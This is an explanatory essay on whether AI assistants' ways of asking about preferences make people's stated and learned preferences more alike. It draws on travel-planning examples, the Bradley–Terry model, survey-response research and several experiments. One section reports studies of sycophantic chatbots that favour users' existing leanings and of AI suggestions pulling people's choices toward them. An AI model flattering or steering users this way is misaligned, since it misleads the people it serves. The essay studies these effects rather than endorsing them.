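# Does AI-driven preference elicitation homogenize the preferences it claims to learn?

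## How AI systems ask people what they want

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking, offering options or observing how the person responds. Market researchers and financial advisers have long done it with questionnaires and interviews, and AI systems now do it too. Recommender systems use people's past clicks and ratings to pick what to show them. Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can ask questions in ordinary sentences. How people are asked can affect their answers, which is an old worry about questionnaires. The worry grows when one system questions millions of people, because it could push all their answers in the same direction and make people with different wishes look alike. This narrowing is called homogenization.

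### A trip to Kyoto

A traveller tells an AI assistant that she would like five days in Kyoto in November. The assistant asks whether her budget is low, medium or high, and whether she cares most about temples, food or gardens, with a button for each answer. She taps "medium" and "food". The assistant then drafts an itinerary with a hotel near the main station, a market on the first morning, an eight o'clock start every day and one expensive dinner. She moves the dinner and accepts the rest.

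The assistant could have influenced the outcome at several points. It asked about budget and interests but not pace, so the traveler's dislike of early mornings never came up. Its buttons had no option for someone who goes to Kyoto to sit in bathhouses and read. It guessed the preferences it hadn't asked about, and might well have made the same guesses for anyone else who tapped "medium" and "food". She saw the draft before she had thought about most of its contents, and whatever she didn't change stayed in the plan. The hotels came from whichever listings the assistant happened to search. If the assistant keeps the accepted plan as evidence of her taste, it will use that plan as the starting point for her next trip.

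Current products have a counterpart for most of this. According to Anthropic's help pages, when someone wants to plan a trip, Claude may first show clickable choices for details such as the budget, and may let people select several answers or rank them. MacRumors (2026) reported on the multiple-choice questions in March. In Anthropic's toolkit for building applications on Claude, the model writes both the questions and the answers, with one to four questions at a time and two to four options each. The documentation warns that the options "won't always cover what users want" and leaves it to developers to add an "Other" box.

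The designer's choices are easier to see in research prototypes, because their instructions are public. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on agents that improve through memory instead of retraining, includes a prompt for a travel assistant that sets the same order of questions for every traveller: type of destination, dates, budget, then specific constraints. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan for several people at once, instructs an agent that has run out of conversation turns to finish the plan and "make reasonable assumptions" about anything missing.

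Whether a chatbot searches for hotels through connected travel apps can also alter which hotels a traveller gets to compare, though she never sees this step. For Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), testers at the travel-news site connected the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps to ChatGPT. The chatbot at first replied that it could not use them, and used them only after more prompting. Claude used connected travel apps with little difficulty. These products change often, so the results may no longer hold.

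### Asking and observing

When the traveller taps "food", she gives a stated preference, which is what a person says, picks or rates when asked. Her past bookings and searches are evidence of revealed preference, which economists infer from what people do. They reason that a choice with consequences is better evidence than a remark. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) argues for asking anyway, because a new user has no history to observe and a returning user may be in a different mood or different company today.

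Many systems both ask people what they want and observe what they do. *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you* (Armstrong, 2026), a post on Google's blog, describes how Gemini starts from the traveller's prompt and, if she has switched the feature on, adds information from her Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. A folder of food pictures can lead to a restaurant suggestion. But observation doesn't avoid the problem of influence, because people book hotels they have seen on lists, and their history partly reflects those lists.

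A query is a request that a person responds to, and it can take a few forms. In a rating, the person judges one item at a time, for example with stars or a thumbs-up. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two items and picks the better one, which people often find easier than giving either a number. With an attribute question, the system asks directly about a property, such as how much to spend or how far to walk. An open question, such as "What makes a holiday good for you?", lets people answer in their own terms, and the system must then interpret their prose.

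These forms of elicitation can give different results for the same person. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had people rank ten features of news articles by importance, and also inferred the weight of each feature from people's choices between pairs of articles. The inferred weights predicted later choices between real articles better than people's own rankings did. Handa and colleagues conclude that self-reported rankings are a poor guide to actual preferences. But the test also consisted of pairwise choices, which gave the inferred weights an advantage.

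### Ask, update, act

Elicitation usually runs in a cycle, and the stages are easy to follow in the system that Handa and colleagues built. The language model GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a news reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them. A statistical model then assigns each feature a range of possible weights, centred on zero and wider for the features that GPT-4 ranked high. It picks the pair of imaginary articles whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and GPT-4 phrases the pair as a question. When the reader chooses an article, the model applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. This raises the probability of every set of weights that made the choice likely and lowers the rest. The model then uses the revised estimate to pick the next question.

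The result is a learned preference, the system's estimate of what this reader wants, including her likely view of articles it hasn't asked her about. If a reader cares about something outside the ten features, the estimate cannot include it, however many questions she answers.

An assistant usually has to act before it has finished asking questions. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on decisions under uncertain preferences, presents a method from 1933 called Thompson sampling. The system randomly draws one plausible version of the user from its current estimate and shows the item that would suit that version best. In the chapter's example, the system has made five observations and estimates the user's taste for a feature at about 1.2, give or take 0.5. Three items score 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3 on that feature, and each item's value to the user is her taste multiplied by its score. Any positive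 draw therefore favours the item that scores 1.0. The item at −0.3 appears only when the draw is negative, which under this estimate happens less than once in a hundred times. After five observations, the user sees almost nothing but one item, and most of what the system learns from then on concerns that item.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from a choice, a system needs a rule that connects choices to preferences. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the difference:

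P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the Kyoto traveller values a quiet inn at 2 and a central hotel at 1. The difference is 1, so she picks the inn with probability 0.73. The probability would be 0.5 if the utilities were equal and 0.95 if the difference were 3. Handa and colleagues calculate each option's utility from its features. For example, the inn's utility would be 2 if the traveller put a weight of 2 on quiet, and the hotel's would be 1 if she put a weight of 1 on location.

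The system can also use the formula to infer preferences from choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that she values the inn one unit more than the hotel or one unit less. She picks the inn. That choice had a probability of 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the system now assigns the first a 73 percent probability. If she makes the same choice in a second, independent comparison, the probability rises to 88 percent.

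This approach assumes that the traveller's utilities exist before the question and don't change while she answers it. Her answers may vary, but only as noise around those fixed utilities. The formula has no term for wording, order or hints. Suppose another traveller is indifferent between the inn and the hotel, but a "recommended" label adds one unit to the inn's appeal. She will pick the inn 73 percent of the time, as often as someone who saw no label and likes the inn one unit more than the hotel. A system that fits this formula to their choices will estimate the same preference for both.

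The guarantees in Stanford's chapter for methods such as Thompson sampling require utilities that do not change over time, though the chapter acknowledges that tastes drift in practice. Some psychologists raise the more basic difficulty that people form certain preferences only when asked about them.

The Bradley–Terry model is also central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training assistants to give answers that people like. First, human raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the differences between scores predict the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the basic version, a single score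 represents the judgments of many raters, and most people who later use the assistant were not among them.

### From conjoint analysis to clarifying questions

Most of these methods predate AI. Marketing researchers took up conjoint analysis in the 1970s. They show people whole products, each with its own price, size and brand, collect choices or rankings, and infer how much people value each attribute. Decision analysts, who advised on questions such as where to build an airport, interviewed clients at length about how much of one goal they would give up for another. In both fields, a person listed the attributes beforehand. Handa and colleagues point out that the automated methods that followed kept this restriction, and so worked mainly in simple domains with known features. A language model can write the list itself in seconds, whether for holidays, prams or news. As a result, a handful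 of models can end up writing lists that used to come from many separate analysts.

Engineers can also train a model's questioning. Montazeralghaem and colleagues, at Google, took written profiles of film watchers and deleted them piece by piece, starting with the most specific facts. They then trained a model to ask the question that would recover each deleted piece. The model asks these questions in the reverse order of the deletions, so it moves from general to specific, with genre early in the conversation and favourite directors late.

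Shopping assistants already combine most forms of query in one session. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that asks about the budget, the recipient and the desired features, shows products while it searches, and lets the shopper mark each one "Not interested" or "More like this". The tool can also draw on earlier conversations if the shopper has turned memory on. It delivers a buyer's guide after a few minutes.

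Often, though, assistants don't ask, as a matter of policy. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to weigh how much a wrong assumption would matter against the inconvenience of a question, and in most cases to attempt the task first. For example, the assistant should ask for details before writing a Valentine's card to a husband, since a generic card is of little use, but if asked for popular colleges in Rochester, it should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has specified a preference, and expects agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to fill in details on their own. This is sensible for any single user, who would tire of being quizzed, but across all users it leaves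 a great many small decisions to the same model's guesses.

Travel planning has become a common test of how well AI systems guess people's preferences. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated travellers preferences that they would disclose only indirectly, and mostly only to an agent that asked about the right subject. In the main test, the best model of mid-2025 drew out 26 percent of the preferences by asking. Today's models are much stronger but still have difficulty. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in conversations where the agent must decide at every turn whether to plan, ask a question or report that no solution exists. The models made mistakes in that decision, and they favoured itineraries that were feasible but exhausting, far from what the travellers' profiles called for. An error in the same direction for many travellers suggests homogenization,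 but a poor match with each profile does not establish that the plans resembled one another.

Such benchmarks also share the assumption built into the Bradley–Terry model. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), another travel benchmark, defines implicit preferences as ones "known to the user" that the assistant cannot observe without eliciting them. Qian and colleagues and Montazeralghaem and colleagues also wrote down their simulated users' preferences before the first question. The travellers in *Trip+* do change their minds, but on a schedule that Chen and colleagues fixed in advance. An agent can fail to discover what these simulated people want but cannot change it, so the scores cannot measure the influence that the Kyoto traveller may have been under.

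An assistant could influence real people's preferences through the questions it asks, the answers and plans it suggests, or the alternatives it presents side by side. Do these make people's preferences more alike than another way of asking would?

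## What it would mean for elicitation to homogenize preferences

Elicitation homogenizes preferences when it makes people's preferences more alike than another way of asking would have. This is a causal claim, so similar answers alone don't establish it. Five travellers may all want an early start in Kyoto because the temples fill up by ten, and they would have wanted one however they were asked.

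The claim that AI elicitation homogenizes preferences has no definite meaning until someone names a baseline, which is the other way of asking. An assistant that drafts itineraries could narrow the range of people's plans compared with an open question, yet widen it compared with a travel agent who sells three package tours. Comparing the same people before and after a conversation isn't enough, because they may have been converging anyway. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups discussed policy questions, some of them after preparing with an AI that guided their reflection. The distance between the two most extreme opinions in a group shrank during discussion in all three conditions. It shrank most among people who had prepared with the AI, and only that extra shrinkage is evidence about the AI.

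### What becomes more alike

People who worry about homogenization may mean different things by it. Underlying preferences could narrow, meaning the preferences people would hold apart from this particular way of asking, if such preferences exist. The preferences people state, the preferences the AI learns, or the outputs people receive, such as plans, products and texts, could also narrow. Any of these can narrow without the others changing.

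Suppose one traveller wants a quiet inn and another wants a central hotel. The assistant elicits and records both preferences correctly, but only one place in its listings has rooms free, so both travellers end up there. The assistant's output is the same for both, although their preferences, their answers and what the assistant recorded about them all differ.

The preferences a system learns become less varied when it fills gaps with whatever is usual. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses a system that asks a few questions and guesses the rest. In the simplest case, there are two equally common types of user with opposite tastes, apart from random exceptions. After a single question, the most accurate guess is that the person matches one type on everything. With ten yes-or-no features, people can hold 1,024 combinations of preferences, but the system will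 attribute only two. The users answered accurately, and their preferences have not changed. If they rewrite the drafts they receive, even the final outputs can stay varied.

When an assistant offers only broad options to choose from, users' stated preferences can become more alike even if its recommendations do not. A traveller who wants ramen and another who wants twelve-course dinners both tap "food", though an open question would have distinguished them. An assistant that also reads their past bookings may still tell them apart and send them to different restaurants.

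Elicitation can make people's underlying preferences more alike while their recorded preferences stay different. Suppose an assistant asks two travellers every evening which garden they liked best. After a week of comparing gardens, both have come to love them. But their saved profiles, which they filled in before the trip, still describe one as a museum-goer and the other as a shopper, and the assistant keeps planning from those profiles.

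Evidence about outputs is therefore weak evidence about preferences. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, prove that outputs can become less varied in a model where preferences never change. Users in the model know what they want, but explaining it to the AI takes effort. The AI returns a weighted average of what the user conveyed and what the population prefers on average. Users with common preferences accept the default output, those with less common preferences explain more, and the most unusual may do the work themselves. When everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, and the difference grows as explaining gets harder. The mismatch is largest for users whose preferences are only just common enough that explaining isn't worth the effort.

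### Spread, averages and one person's range

Homogenization is a reduction in between-person spread, which is how much people differ from one another. The average can change without it. If a new assistant gets every traveller to start the day an hour later, the average moves by an hour, but the gap between the early riser and the late riser stays the same. Castro and colleagues also separate the two effects. In their model, an AI with a slight political slant shifts the average article that journalists produce with it, but the spread of articles narrows even when the AI has no slant.

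Within-person range, the variety of one person's own choices, can also change independently of the differences between people. Suppose Ana spends every holiday in museums and Ben spends every holiday on the beach, until an assistant gets both of them to alternate. Each now has more varied holidays, but they no longer differ from each other. The reverse can also happen, if two people used to alternate and now one goes only to museums and the other only to the beach. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns when comparing people's own choices with those of generic and personalized AI agents.

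### A pull toward a suggestion

A simple model shows how a suggestion affects spread. Let x be the answer a person would give under the baseline, a the answer the system suggests, and w the weight the person gives to the suggestion, from 0 to 1. The person then states

s = (1 − w)x + wa

At w = 0 the suggestion has no effect, and at w = 1 the person adopts it outright. If two people see the same suggestion and give it the same weight, the term wa is the same in both answers and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between their answers is therefore (1 − w) times their original difference. Variance, a standard measure of spread, averages squared differences, so it is multiplied by (1 − w)². At w = 0.3, each difference shrinks to 70 percent of its original size and the variance shrinks to 49 percent.

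The table applies this to five travellers who, without a suggestion, would start their days between seven and eleven. The last three rows use w = 0.3.

| What happens | Start times | Average | Variance (hours squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 7:00, 8:00, 9:00, 10:00, 11:00 | 9:00 | 2.00 |
| Everyone starts an hour later | 8:00, 9:00, 10:00, 11:00, 12:00 | 10:00 | 2.00 |
| Everyone sees 8:00 | 7:18, 8:00, 8:42, 9:24, 10:06 | 8:42 | 0.98 |
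| Everyone sees 9:00 | 7:36, 8:18, 9:00, 9:42, 10:24 | 9:00 | 0.98 |
| The two early risers see 6:00, the two late risers 12:00, the fifth traveller 9:00 | 6:42, 7:24, 9:00, 10:36, 11:18 | 9:00 | 3.14 |

Suggesting 8:00 reduces the variance as much as suggesting 9:00 does. Only the effect on the average differs. A suggestion of 9:00 leaves the average unchanged, so a study that compared averages would find no effect. Opposite suggestions at the same weight raise the variance by more than half. The gap between two groups widens whenever the suggestions are further apart than the groups were. People within each group still become more alike. The two early risers, for example, go from an hour apart to 42 minutes.

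The pull alone does not destroy information. The travellers keep their order, and given w and a, a system could recover x. But nobody knows each person's w, and a system that relies on the standard Bradley–Terry formula will treat the answers as people's actual preferences. If people have to tap one of a few buttons, the pull can also lead two people with different preferences to tap the same one, so their answers no longer distinguish them.

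Experiments give some idea of how large w is. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, aggressive or cautious, and could revise their own. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations passed through to people's final portfolios, so the two groups moved apart. If everyone had seen the same portfolio and given it that weight, about 40 percent of the original variance would have remained.

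People don't seem to defer to AI more than to other advisers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment on forecasts in which participants moved 38 or 41 percent of the way toward an AI's advice, depending on the kind of AI, and 44 percent of the way toward a human expert's. Forecasts have right answers and most preferences don't, so these results may not carry over to preferences. If they do, AI could homogenize preferences more than human advisers do only by giving many people the same suggestion, whereas different travel agents, for example, will recommend different hotels.

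Real people also differ in how much weight they give a suggestion. In the pension experiment, about a fifth made no revision, and the rest moved roughly halfway to the suggestion. Uneven weights add some spread, because people who follow the suggestion move away from those who ignore it. Let w be the fraction of the way a person moves. If w is unrelated to people's preferences, the new variance is the old variance times the average of (1 − w)², plus the variance of w times the squared distance between the suggestion and the average preference. With a fifth of people at w = 0 and the rest at 0.5, the first term is 40 percent of the old variance. The second term is small unless the suggestion is extreme. The suggestion would have to lie nearly four standard deviations from the average preference before total spread increased.

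### Persuasion, sycophancy, polarization and monoculture

Persuasion can change many minds without reducing disagreement. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) uses a series of randomized trials to show that people on both sides of politics update toward the information they receive by roughly the same amount. In one of Coppock's examples, arguments for immigration raise support a little among both opponents and supporters. This matches the case in the table where everyone starts an hour later. Under the pull model, people far from the suggestion move more than people close to it. An assistant's suggestions would homogenize preferences only if they draw people toward a point rather than move everyone by a similar amount, and which of these happens is an empirical question.

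Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and side with them, should work against homogenization because each user hears a case for her own leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 American adults and 30 decision tasks, from sharing money with a stranger to choosing investments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to be more supportive.

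The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart on average, and the chat reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. One group came down by 0.11 and the other went up by 0.10, so the overall average barely moved. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted that the gap would widen. With the more supportive chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat.

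Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from the chatbot and discount the flattery they have come to expect. So sycophancy did push people apart, but at its ordinary strength it had less effect than the information, which brought them closer together. The experiment found a smaller gap between group averages, which doesn't establish that people within each group became more alike.

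Whether polarization is the opposite of homogenization depends on which sense of polarization is meant. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine. In the sense called dispersion, a population is more polarized when its opinions vary more overall, so homogenization is the reverse. In the sense called coverage, it is more polarized when its opinions occupy less of the possible range. Two tightly packed camps with nobody in between are polarized in both senses, yet each camp may have become uniform. The travellers who saw opposite suggestions moved in that direction.

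People who can influence public opinion may even prefer to divide it. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an elite pays to shift public opinion to get the policy it wants. When AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite intervenes in more situations and moves opinion faster toward sharp division. The result depends on the model's assumptions about what the elite gains, but it shows that large-scale influence need not make people alike.

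Algorithmic monoculture concerns who makes decisions, or what they use to make them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, define it as the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, such as hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) mentions the worry that "choices and preferences will become homogeneous" under algorithmic curation, but then turns to employers and lenders. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studies a related harm called outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. Job applicants could suffer this harm even if their preferences remained as varied as before.

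The arguments about monoculture apply only in part to preferences. Hedden and Raghavan answer the fear that a shared algorithm will exclude people by arguing that, with a fixed number of jobs, it leaves as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would. This reply doesn't work for preferences, which have no fixed total and could all narrow at once. The objection they find more compelling, that a variety of algorithms yields more information than a single one of similar quality, still applies. A thousand answers that lean toward one suggestion are a poorer guide to what a thousand people want than answers given without it.

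Homogenization can happen without monoculture, because separate assistants can suggest the same thing if they learned from the same data. In Bommasani's tests, shared training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Monoculture also doesn't guarantee homogenization, since one assistant can suggest different things to different people.

### The argument and what would refute it

The case that AI-driven elicitation homogenizes preferences needs four premises:

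1. The way a system elicits preferences influences people's answers.
2. The influence points the same way for different people.
3. The system, or whoever runs it, treats the influenced answers as what people want.
4. Without the influence, people's answers would have differed more, and in ways that matter.

Elicitation has no influence in a given setting if people randomly assigned to two ways of asking give answers with the same average and spread. Choi and colleagues rule this out for their pension advice. But their participants had already built their own portfolios, which they could stick to. A traveller who sees a draft plan before she has thought about her trip may follow it more closely, while someone with strong views about hotels may ignore it.

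Influence that "points the same way" must lead people to the same place. If every traveller moves an hour later, the differences between them stay the same. If the early risers move later and the late risers earlier, they become more alike, even though they have moved in opposite directions. This premise would be false if suggestions varied enough from person to person, as they might with personalized defaults. Suggestions can also vary without personalization. The aggressive and the cautious portfolio in the pension experiment came from two OpenAI models given identical information. When Choi and colleagues put the same request to one of them, GPT-4o, a hundred times, its most frequent portfolio appeared only 16 times. But the chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment tailored their arguments to each user and still made people more alike.

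A system could guard against its own influence on answers by discounting those that match its suggestion, asking again in different words, or using an answer for one trip and then discarding it. Any of these would weaken the third premise. But many systems treat people's answers as what they want, even when the two clearly differ. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that truthfulness was the value people requested most, yet they sometimes picked the response with more errors. Training on those picks could make a model less truthful.

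*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities mattered to them in an AI's responses and then rated 29,347 responses. When other people saw a model as strong on some quality, those who prioritized that quality tended to favour the model. But they did not favour individual responses whose text showed more measurable signs of the quality. An assistant that adjusts those textual features to match someone's stated priorities could therefore miss what that person rewards. Such errors would amount to homogenization only if they also made the estimates of different people's preferences more alike.

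The fourth premise fails if the lost differences had no value. Travellers who don't care when they start may answer an open question more or less at random, and they lose nothing if a suggestion brings their answers together. The premise also fails if people had differed because some were misinformed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the convergence on those tasks came from learning. People converged to a similar degree on tasks that depended on their own preferences, where it is harder to tell whether they had learned something or merely deferred to the chatbot.

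Even if all four premises hold, they show only that stated and learned preferences have narrowed, and that outputs probably have too. Underlying preferences narrow only if people also come to want what the elicitation led them to say, and if they had preferences of their own before anyone asked.

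## Whether people have settled preferences to report

An assistant can distort a traveller's preference only if she already has one. Someone who has never considered whether she prefers inns or hotels may form a view only because the assistant asked. Psychologists and political scientists have argued for decades about how common this is, and the meaning of homogenization depends on the answer.

### Stored preferences and constructed ones

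The simplest account, on which the Bradley–Terry model is based, is that people have stored preferences and report them when asked. Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct a preference while answering, especially when the choice is complex or unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes and surgery.

Slovic's main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people favour one option when they choose and the other when they set a price. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one such experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with these two bets:

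- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. People first chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, yet about 88 percent put a higher price on the riskier one. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent priced the riskier one higher.

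This inconsistency can cost people money. Someone might prefer the safer of two bets but value it at $2.50 and the riskier one at $4. An experimenter could sell her the riskier bet for $4, let her swap it for the safer one, buy that back for $2.50, and repeat the cycle, making $1.50 each time.

Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing focus more on the odds. Consistent with this, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when experimenters replaced the money with prizes such as a cinema pass. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit the finding and got reversals anyway. Others eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a traveller tapping buttons faces.

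The method also affected how much people seemed to differ. If a share p of people give one answer and the rest give the other, two people picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For the casino bets, that probability was 50 percent when people chose and 21 percent when they set prices. Gamblers' tastes would therefore look similar in data from a system that asked for prices, but evenly divided in data from one that offered choices. Slovic does not treat either method as revealing the true preference.

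### Sampling from mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, developed a related account for political opinions. They propose that most people hold conflicting reasons to favour one side or the other, and answer a question by averaging the reasons that come to mind. Reasons they have thought about recently are more likely to come up. In one survey, a teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools needed money. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and never mentioned schools. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, about three quarters showed some ambivalence on each of three issues.

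A version of Zaller and Feldman's example shows how sampling affects the differences between people. Four fifths of one traveller's considerations favour an inn, and four fifths of another's favour a hotel. If each answers with the first consideration that comes to mind, they will disagree 68 percent of the time. If the assistant mentions hot baths just before asking, they may both think of a reason to favour the inn and so agree. Neither traveller's mix of considerations has changed, so they may well disagree again next week. Thinking for longer increases disagreement. If each goes with the majority of three considerations, they will disagree 81 percent of the time.

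Some people may have no relevant considerations at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews with the same American voters over four years. On a typical issue, about 65% took the same side two years later, when 50% would have done so by chance. According to Zaller and Feldman, Converse argued that many people lacked a meaningful opinion but politely picked an answer, almost at random. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

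Zaller and Feldman found similar instability over six months in 1980. Only 45 to 55 percent of people gave the same answer twice, and chance alone would have produced about 30 percent. But they reject the idea that every unstable answer reflects a non-attitude, because the teacher whose answer changed held strong opinions both times. Other researchers argue from the same evidence that people have stable attitudes and that vague questions make their answers fluctuate. Both theories can explain why a person's answers vary around a steady average. In a later essay, Zaller acknowledged that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

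These accounts imply different things about an assistant whose questions lead a thousand travellers to say they want an inn:

- If the travellers had stored preferences, the assistant has either recorded many of them wrongly or changed them.
- If they constructed their preferences, similar cues produced similar preferences without overwriting anything. What may be lost is the variety that other cues would have produced.
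- If they sampled from mixed considerations, their differences persist, but the assistant loses them when it saves today's answer as a lasting preference.
- If they had non-attitudes, no preferences became more alike, although the assistant now has a record of a thousand people who want an inn.

Researchers can still compare two ways of asking in all four cases. But where people construct their preferences when asked, there is no existing preference that could make one group's answers more accurate than the other's.

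### What survey experiments changed

Survey researchers have spent decades varying their questions to see how the answers change. Most of their experiments measured changes in the average, but one can also roughly calculate the spread of answers from the published percentages.

The order of questions can have a large effect on people's answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37 percent of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States. Among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, 73 percent said they would. The earlier question presumably made them think about fairness. Support almost doubled, but respondents disagreed with each other only a little less.

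| How researchers asked | Result | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two bets | About half chose each | 50% |
| Set a price for each bet | 88% priced the riskier bet higher | 21% |
| Choose between two road-safety programmes | 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life | 44% |
| Fill in the figure that makes the programmes equally attractive | Answers implied that 4% would choose that programme | 8% |
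| Ask about communist reporters first | 37% would admit them | 47% |
| Ask about American reporters first | 73% would admit communist reporters | 39% |

The road-safety experiment Slovic describes shows how much disagreement can fall when the question is asked differently. Most people put lives ahead of cost when they chose between programmes, but when they had to fill in a missing number, such as a cost, almost everyone's answer favoured the cheaper programme.

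A cue given to everyone doesn't affect everyone equally. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments in which question order moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important. It had no effect on other people. A shared cue can also widen the differences between groups. In another experiment, people first said what came to mind when they thought of a liberal or a conservative. Their later answers were more ideologically consistent, but only if they already leaned liberal or conservative. If liberals give more consistently liberal answers and conservatives more consistently conservative ones, the two groups should differ more.

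The wording of a question may not affect the answers. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, compared questions that framed an issue with questions without the framing. The frames changed the pattern of support on two of four issues, and he found only modest evidence that they made a person's answers steadier.

The order of the possible answers matters too. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) analysed a survey that showed Americans a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. A third of them saw the list in reverse. When honesty was third on the list, 66 percent of people chose it, compared with 48 percent when it was third from last. Good manners fell from 26 percent when listed first to 10 percent when listed last.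 Krosnick and Alwin suggest that people reading a list give early items more thought and often stop at the first acceptable answer. Assignment to the two lists was not fully random, though they think this made the effect look smaller than it was.

These are big changes in what people picked, but they hardly affected how much people agreed. By a calculation from the published percentages, two people who saw the list in the same order would have shared about 1.00 of their three choices, averaged over the two orders, compared with 0.97 if half the sample had seen each order. A shared order therefore made people look slightly more alike than a mixture of orders would have. This suggests that an assistant could avoid pushing everyone toward the same answers by shuffling its buttons, though doing so would add noise to each person's answer.

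Offering a "don't know" option can remove apparent disagreement that comes from guessing. Suppose 60 people out of 100 support a policy and the other 40 have no opinion but guess. About 80 will say they support it and 20 will say they oppose it, so two people picked at random will disagree about 32 percent of the time. If the 40 say "don't know" instead, everyone who gives an opinion agrees. Real surveys are less tidy, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews survey research showing that answers shift dramatically when researchers add this option.

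A middle option can reduce the recorded spread without moving the average. If a population is split evenly between −1 and +1, and a fifth of each side moves to a new option at 0, the variance falls from 1 to 0.8. If those people were always undecided, no real difference was lost, because the two-option question had exaggerated how far apart they were.

Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they hear. It raises average agreement, but whether it narrows or widens the spread of answers depends on how many people really agree. If one in five of those who disagree says "agree" anyway, a statement with 70 percent real support gets 76 percent, and the chance that two randomly chosen people answer differently falls from 42 to 36 percent. A statement with 30 percent real support gets 44 percent, and that chance rises from 42 to 49 percent.

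Some respondents will give opinions on laws that researchers have invented. If they guess at random, their answers can split evenly, which is the most disagreement possible on a yes-or-no question. But they may agree with one another if the law's name suggests something pleasant.

### Inconsistent ratings in AI training data

In RLHF, raters' answers become training data, including any from raters who have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference depends on what the rater notices at the time. A measurement artifact arises from the rating process, for example when a rater misreads the task. A genuine preference reflects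 the rater's values or tastes, though it may not be fully formed.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A researcher can repeat an item on another occasion, reword it, reverse the order of two responses, or compare a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. Failure on a repeated item suggests a non-attitude, while failure on a reworded one suggests a constructed preference. The tests cannot detect raters who interpret the task differently but consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test even though their disagreement may be about what the word means.

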